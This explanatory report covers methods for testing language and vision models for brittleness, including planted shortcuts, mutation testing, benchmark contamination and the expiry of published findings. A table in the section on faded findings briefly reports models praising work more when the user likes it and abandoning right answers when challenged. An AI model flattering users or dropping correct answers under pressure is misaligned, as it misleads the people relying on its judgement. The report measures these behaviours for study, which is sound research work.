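When the examiner knew about the tag, heat maps could show that a model relied on it. On the hand X-rays, four kinds of heat map scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that lit up only the tag, where 1 means identical. But heat maps of clean models also lit up the tag when it was in the picture, scoring 0.46 to 0.61, so an examiner could easily have concluded that a clean model relied on it. Every kind of heat map worked poorly for the blurred background, even when the examiner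 knew about it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning given |
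|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group clearly rejected the shortcut model without a warning, and only the people who saw concept scores did so with one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective against unknown shortcuts. That seems slightly too strong, since heat maps and concept scores lowered the median rating by a point for the shortcut model and not for the clean one, though a drop that small would not have kept the model out of use.

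Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They planted three shortcuts in pictures of simple shapes and, for each one, trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it, and tested the classifier on models it hadn't seen. Its accuracy ranged from 57% to 100%, where guessing gives 50%. On one dataset, it identified the kind of model from heat maps at least 98% of the time, even for pictures in which a person could see no sign of the shortcut.

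This shows that the information exists, but not that an examiner can use it. The classifier had learned from 70 models with the same planted shortcut and 70 without it. Someone examining a single model for an unknown shortcut has no such examples, so the conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues still holds for an examiner in that position.

No single heat-map method works best for all text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tested four common methods on planted word-based shortcuts and found that settings other researchers had dismissed as inferior sometimes worked better. A tester should therefore try a method on a planted shortcut similar to the suspected one before trusting the method.

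### Grading a set of tests with injected faults

Software engineers have long used a similar idea, called mutation testing. They make many copies of a program, put one small fault in each, and count how many of the faulty copies, or mutants, fail at least one test:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants caught}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{mutants that behave like the original}}$$

Suppose a program calculates journey times and adds 24 hours when the arrival time is earlier than the departure time. One mutant, a deliberately altered copy of the program, leaves out that addition. If the tests include only daytime trains, the mutant will pass, and the engineer will know to add a train that runs past midnight. Engineers exclude mutants that behave exactly like the original, and researchers exclude models that ignored a planted shortcut, because neither has a weakness for a test to find.

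In a neural network, a tester can plant the fault in the training data, the training program or the trained network. The resulting mutants could then be used to grade how well a set of altered inputs exposes faults. Suppose ten fake-news detectors have each learned a different shortcut, and one judges articles by length. Adding typos probably won't expose that detector, but shortening the articles should. The tester also needs several networks without the planted fault for comparison, because retraining alone can change the results.

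Injecting faults takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for an easier way to judge how thorough a test is. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons (its basic computing units) that at least one test input activates. It is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed it as a better measure for neural networks than code coverage, since almost any input runs the same lines of code. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which seemed to leave much untested.

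But covering more neurons does not mean finding more faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, modified existing attack methods to generate test inputs with higher coverage. These inputs exposed fewer defects and looked less natural, and the networks' answers to them were more concentrated on a few labels. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had reached a similarly sceptical conclusion.

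A likely reason is that activating a neuron does not show whether the network uses it properly. If a detector judges articles by length, ordinary test articles already activate the neurons that respond to length. Tests can therefore reach full coverage without exposing the shortcut.

### What a positive result means

Once researchers know a test's error rates, they can work out how far to trust its results. Suppose 200 of 1,000 systems are brittle, and a test flags 75% of the brittle systems and 5% of the sound ones. It flags 150 brittle systems and 40 sound ones, so 79% of its 190 positive results are correct. Of the 810 systems that pass, 50 (6%) are brittle.

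In general, if $b$ is the share of systems that are brittle, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{brittle} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + a(1-b)}, \qquad P(\text{brittle} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{(1-d)\,b}{(1-d)\,b + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

The same test can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on how common brittleness is.

| Share of systems that are brittle | Positive results that are right | Passing systems that are brittle |
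|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 79% | 6% |
| 60% | 96% | 28% |

If brittleness is rare, most alarms are false, so the tester should confirm each one by another method. Passing the test is weak evidence that a system is robust if brittleness is common. The share of brittle systems is usually unknown, so a careful tester will try several plausible values for it.

Errors in the false-alarm and detection rates matter as much. If the false-alarm rate were 39%, the upper limit for the audio test, instead of 5%, only about a third of the positive results would be right when 20% of systems are brittle. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, researchers would need to test about 60 clean systems with no false alarms. To measure a detection rate near 75% to within 10 percentage points, they would need about 70 brittle ones.

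### Planted and natural weaknesses

A test's detection rate on planted shortcuts may overstate its detection rate on natural ones. Researchers tend to plant cues that are easy to define, such as a tag or a red square, and often attach them to every example of one label. Natural shortcuts can be faint, spread over the whole input, or only partly linked to the label. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, the tag and stripes were easier to find than the blur, which is closer to a natural difference between cameras. A test that misses a red square will probably miss subtler shortcuts too, but finding the square doesn't show that a test can find them. The results would be more useful if researchers planted cues of several kinds and strengths and reported a detection rate for each.

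The clean systems raise a similar problem. Researchers can confirm that a model doesn't use the planted shortcut, but it may have learned others from the original data, as the crowd noise in the applause clips suggests. If it has, some alarms that look false will be correct.

Most of these studies also use small models, because training many copies of them is cheap. BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and the 200 models that Cardozo and colleagues trained for each shortcut only had to recognise simple shapes. Training 100 copies of a leading language model from scratch would cost too much. A developer could instead train copies of a finished model a little further to add a weakness. That would measure how well a test finds weaknesses added late in training, which may be easier or harder to find than those a model learns from its original data.

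## How a test stops detecting brittleness over time

A test that found brittleness in the leading models of 2023 may find none in today's models. The weakness may be gone, or developers may have trained newer models on the test's items or on the kind of change the test makes, in which case the test now misses brittleness that is still there.

Suppose an older model failed the train question whenever the tester added "the next day", and a newer model correctly answers 26 and a half hours. The newer model may have learned to keep track of dates. It may have seen this exact question and its answer in training. Or its developer may have trained it on thousands of timetable questions with "the next day" added, so that it handles the phrase for any train but still fails if the train crosses a time zone.

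Developers can legitimately train a model on the kinds of change a test uses. If the model then handles new questions changed in the same ways, it is no longer brittle under those changes. But testers usually treat the changes they try as a sample of all the changes users might make, and that sample stops being representative once developers fix the model's failures on those changes in particular. Suppose a model fails under 10 of 50 kinds of change, and a public test covers five of the 50, including one that makes the model fail. If the developer fixes that failure, the model passes the whole test but still fails under nine other kinds of change.

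The original result may also have overstated brittleness, as it did for some models on GSM-Symbolic, where harder numbers explained part of the drop in accuracy.

### Which published findings have faded

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited claims about language models. They ran each claim's test on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with release date. They then compared the end of the line with the original result:

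$$e = \frac{\text{effect on the trend line on September 30, 2026}}{\text{effect in the original paper}}$$

A claim counts as expired if $e$ is 0.2 or less. For example, Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. That claim would expire when the trend line reached 11%, a fifth of the original rate, although anyone using a model with that error rate would still have to check every reference. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 now rarely invent citations.

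The table shows the results, with examples that resemble brittleness.

| Verdict | Claims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Failing at arithmetic in other bases; missing facts in the middle of a long text; abandoning a right answer when challenged; declining to answer more often in Arabic than in English |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | The reversal curse; preferring longer answers when judging |
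| Persists | 8 (16%) | |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Praising work more when the user likes it |

The reversal curse is a model's failure to use a fact in the opposite direction from the one it learned. For example, a model may know who someone's mother is but fail when asked who that woman's child is. Tests that ask a model to count the letters in a word have also stopped catching failures, but those failures came from low ability rather than brittleness.

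Even after a claim has expired, the effect can remain strong in some models, because the trend line averages over small and large ones. The effect may also have reversed. Models once preferred abstracts written by AI, but the trend line now shows them leaning the other way. A judge that marks abstracts down because AI wrote them is still reacting to something that may not matter.

The verdicts can't show why an effect faded. Developers could have trained on the original tests, which had been public for months or years, and they had the most reason to do so for widely cited failures like the ones this study selected. Two-digit addition in base 9, for example, has only 5,184 possible problems, so a developer could include them all in training. But the expired claims cover many unrelated tasks and mostly concern abilities, while the claims that persisted mostly concern preferences and judgement.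 General improvement explains this pattern more simply than separate training on each test, though both probably contributed.

The study also does not give a general rate at which brittleness findings expire. Even if the 50 claims were a random sample, the 95% interval around 44% would run from about 31% to 58%, and only some of the claims concern brittleness.

### Rewording as a defence against contamination

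Rewording a benchmark's questions is a limited remedy when a model may have seen them in training, because memorised answers carry over easily from one wording to another. In an early experiment, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023, *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*) had a language model rephrase the test questions of three benchmarks, trained small models on the rephrased questions, and tested them on the originals. Llama 2 7B rose from 45.3% to 88.5% on MMLU, and Llama 2 13B from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. The MMLU models went through the rephrased questions 16 times, which is much heavier exposure than an accidental leak would cause.

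Developers often look for contamination by searching the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. A search for ten matching words in a row found none of the rephrased MMLU questions. This was partly expected, because the rephrasing method rewrites a question until a similar check no longer flags it. Yang and colleagues also found accidental copies, with rephrased versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems appearing in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises generated by an OpenAI model.

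A two-stage search found rephrased test questions in the training data. A program picks the training examples closest in meaning to each test question, and GPT-4 then judges whether any of them is the same question in other words. On MMLU, this method scored an F1 of 0.94 to 0.99 for rephrased questions. But the pairs it had to reject were random, so the score doesn't measure how well it distinguishes a rephrased question from one that is only similar.

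That distinction can be hard to draw. One GSM8K test question gives Emil's age and asks for the combined age of his father and brother. A GSM8K training question tells the same story about Diane, Alex and Allison with different numbers. A model trained on Diane's question may solve Emil's by following the same steps, and a test that swaps names and numbers would not expose this.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of updating a benchmark to resist contamination. They chose ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, after three detection methods found no sign that the models had seen the five benchmarks used. They then deliberately contaminated each model, either mildly, with one training pass over the benchmark mixed with 20,000 ordinary training examples, or intensively, with three passes over the benchmark alone.

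Let $R(M, D)$ be the list of marks, 1 or 0, that model $M$ gets on benchmark $D$. Let $D^S$ be the updated benchmark, $M^D$ the model after training on the original one, and $H$ the share of questions on which two lists differ. An update should score well on both of these measures:

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - H\big(R(M,D),\,R(M,D^S)\big)$$

$$\text{resistance} = 1 - H\big(R(M,D^S),\,R(M^D,D^S)\big)$$

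Fidelity is high if an uncontaminated model gets the same questions right before and after the update. Resistance is high if training on the original benchmark doesn't change the model's marks on the updated one. The table shows the percentage of marks that changed under intensive contamination, averaged over the ten models, so lower numbers mean higher fidelity or resistance. RepliQA is a benchmark about invented people and places.

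| Version of the test | MMLU, changed by the update | MMLU, changed by contamination | RepliQA, changed by contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 14.8 | 40.3 |
| Typos | 7.3 | 14.6 | 33.4 |
| Synonyms | 6.5 | 14.1 | 31.2 |
| Chinese translation | 23.9 | 14.5 | 4.1 |
| Several changes combined | 31.4 | 11.1 | 19.7 |
| New question analysing the same material | 33.4 | 3.6 | Not tested |

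RepliQA provides the clearest evidence because its facts are invented, so a model can't have learned them elsewhere. Rewording the questions barely changed the uncontaminated models' scores, probably because they got almost every question wrong however it was worded. Most of the change in scores after contamination must therefore come from memorised answers, and about three-quarters of that change remained when words were replaced with synonyms (31.2 out of 40.3).

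On MMLU, neither typos nor synonyms offered useful protection. Some marks there may have changed for reasons other than memorised answers, because further training on any material can turn a borderline answer right or wrong.

Translation into Chinese blocked most of the memorised answers on RepliQA but made no difference on MMLU. It also failed in the earlier experiment, where Llama 2 7B was trained on Chinese translations of MMLU's questions and options and then scored 74.3% on the English originals.

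Sun and colleagues tested 16 ways of updating benchmark questions without changing their meaning, and none resisted contamination significantly better than the original questions on all five benchmarks. In four other methods, a language model wrote new questions based on the old ones. All four resisted contamination significantly better than the originals on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the only benchmarks on which the team tried them. But the new questions may test something else. For example, one original asks for the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide, and its replacement asks how that reaction compares with other acid-base reactions. The language model also wrote the answers, so someone has to check them.

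The paper concludes that no method combines high fidelity with high resistance. For a brittleness tester, low fidelity may mean that the edits were unfair, or that the model is brittle and its marks change even when a fair edit rewords the question. Some of the 6.5% of marks that changed with synonyms may therefore reflect real brittleness.

Contamination can make a model look either brittle or robust on a brittleness test. If the model has memorised the original items and the edits stop some of those answers from working, its score falls on the variants and the test indicates brittleness. If it has also memorised the variants, or the original answers still work on them, its score holds steady and the test detects no brittleness.

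### Training on one kind of change

A developer can also train a model on one kind of change, such as typos, without using any test items. This sometimes protects the model against other kinds of change. In the image research that Taori and colleagues describe, training on artificially altered pictures helped classifiers handle some natural changes but not others.

KataGo learned to stop the original ring attack but still lost to close variations on it. After Ravuru and Srivastava made the language model BERT rely less on the shortcuts they had found, it did better on a separate test but still made many mistakes.

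These systems are small or specialised, and direct evidence on leading language models seems scarce. Showing that a model now handles typos gives some reason to expect fewer failures with missing spaces, but very little reason to expect fewer with synonyms.

### Telling the explanations apart

New items and new kinds of change separate the explanations, because each predicts a different set of results.

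| Explanation | Public items, old change | New items, old change | New items, new change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakness has gone | Holds up | Holds up | Holds up |
| The model trained on the items | Holds up | Fails | Fails |
| The model trained on that kind of change | Holds up | Holds up | Fails |

"Fails" here means a clear loss of accuracy between a set's own originals and variants. Low accuracy on the new originals may just mean that the new questions are harder. If $A$ is accuracy on the originals and $B$ accuracy on the variants, the quantity to measure is

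$$D = (A_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{new}}) - (A_{\text{public}} - B_{\text{public}})$$

Suppose a recent model scores 96% on the public originals and 95% on their variants, but 90% on the new originals and 81% on their variants. It loses 1 point on the public set and 9 on the new set, so $D$ is 8. This difference may come from contamination, harsher new variants, or both. To separate the two, the tester runs both sets on a model released before the public test existed. If the older model loses 13 points on the public set and 15 on the new one, harsher variants account for about 2 of the 8 points, leaving about 6 unexplained.

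This takes many items. With 500 in each set and a standard deviation of 35 points in the loss per item, those 6 points would have a standard error of about 3 if the two models' errors were unrelated, so the result would be barely distinguishable from chance.

An older model is also the best check on a new kind of change. If the older model loses about as much accuracy from the new change as from the old one, and the recent model loses accuracy only from the new one, selective training is the likely explanation. If the older model loses little accuracy from the new change, the recent model's success with it is only weak evidence that the old weakness is gone.

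Older models are becoming unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that 10 of the 15 models named in its study could no longer be queried on August 17, 2026. Testers can prepare for this by keeping copies of some open-weight models and saving every answer from the commercial ones.

Training records are the most direct evidence of whether a model trained on a test, but few outsiders can see those of a leading commercial model. A developer's statement that it searched the training data for test items means little unless the developer also explains how it searched, since searches for matching words miss paraphrases. Searching for items also won't show whether the model trained on the kind of change the test makes. To learn that, a tester needs to know what artificial variations the developer added to the data.

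### Keeping a test useful

Every result needs a date and the exact names of the models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 studies comparing language models and found that the median model was 474 days old, almost 16 months, when the study appeared. Queen and Zou found that most of the claims they tested had expired or clearly weakened within 15 months of publication. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, cites an April 2026 paper that found doctoral students outperform generative AI, though all its AI answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

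An older result may remain the best evidence about the system the researchers studied, as *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out. A hospital still running that system needs the old result more than a new one about its successor.

Testers should keep some variants private, along with the original items behind them, but a company that runs a model on its own servers still receives every question the tester sends. Repeated use also makes a private test less reliable. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, all equally good, to a test with a standard error of 2 points. The highest score will be about 3.7 points above their true level by luck, even if nobody has seen the items. Testers can reduce this effect by limiting how often each developer may submit.

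When test questions are private, outsiders can't check them for faults, as with the irrelevant-clause questions that Apple never released. A reasonable compromise is to publish each batch of questions when a new one replaces it. Yang and colleagues go further and recommend questions that testers use only once, such as those in weekly programming contests.

The new batch should include kinds of change that earlier batches did not. If every batch swaps names and numbers, developers can prepare for the next one without seeing it. Testers should also keep some old kinds of change, and report those results separately, so that they can compare results across batches. They should recheck old answer keys too. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studied five popular tests of factual knowledge in which some answers are now out of date, so a model can lose marks for giving the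 correct current answer.

Testers should retest after each model update. *The Moving Target* tested three generations of each of four open model families on five trustworthiness benchmarks. Scores changed between consecutive generations by much more than chance would explain, so a result for one generation is a poor substitute for testing the next.

A model's score can change after an update even if its ability hasn't. In 2023, VentureBeat reported that GPT-4's success rate on a question about prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between its March and June versions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that the model had become less capable. It had begun to respond differently to certain prompts, and users needed slightly different wording to bring out the same ability. The drop still affected anyone whose software relied on the old prompt.

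Retesting works best with questions that are sensitive to change. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, NinjaHawk (2026) tried 2,336 questions on Claude Opus 5.5, four times each, and found that the model got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong. The daily test therefore used 78 questions that the model sometimes missed. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days and 57.1% in the last ten, which is well within chance variation. With a standard error of 1.8 points, the comparison could reliably detect only changes of about 4 points or more on those questions. A test for brittleness should also include some questions that the model always gets right, because an update can cause it to start missing them.
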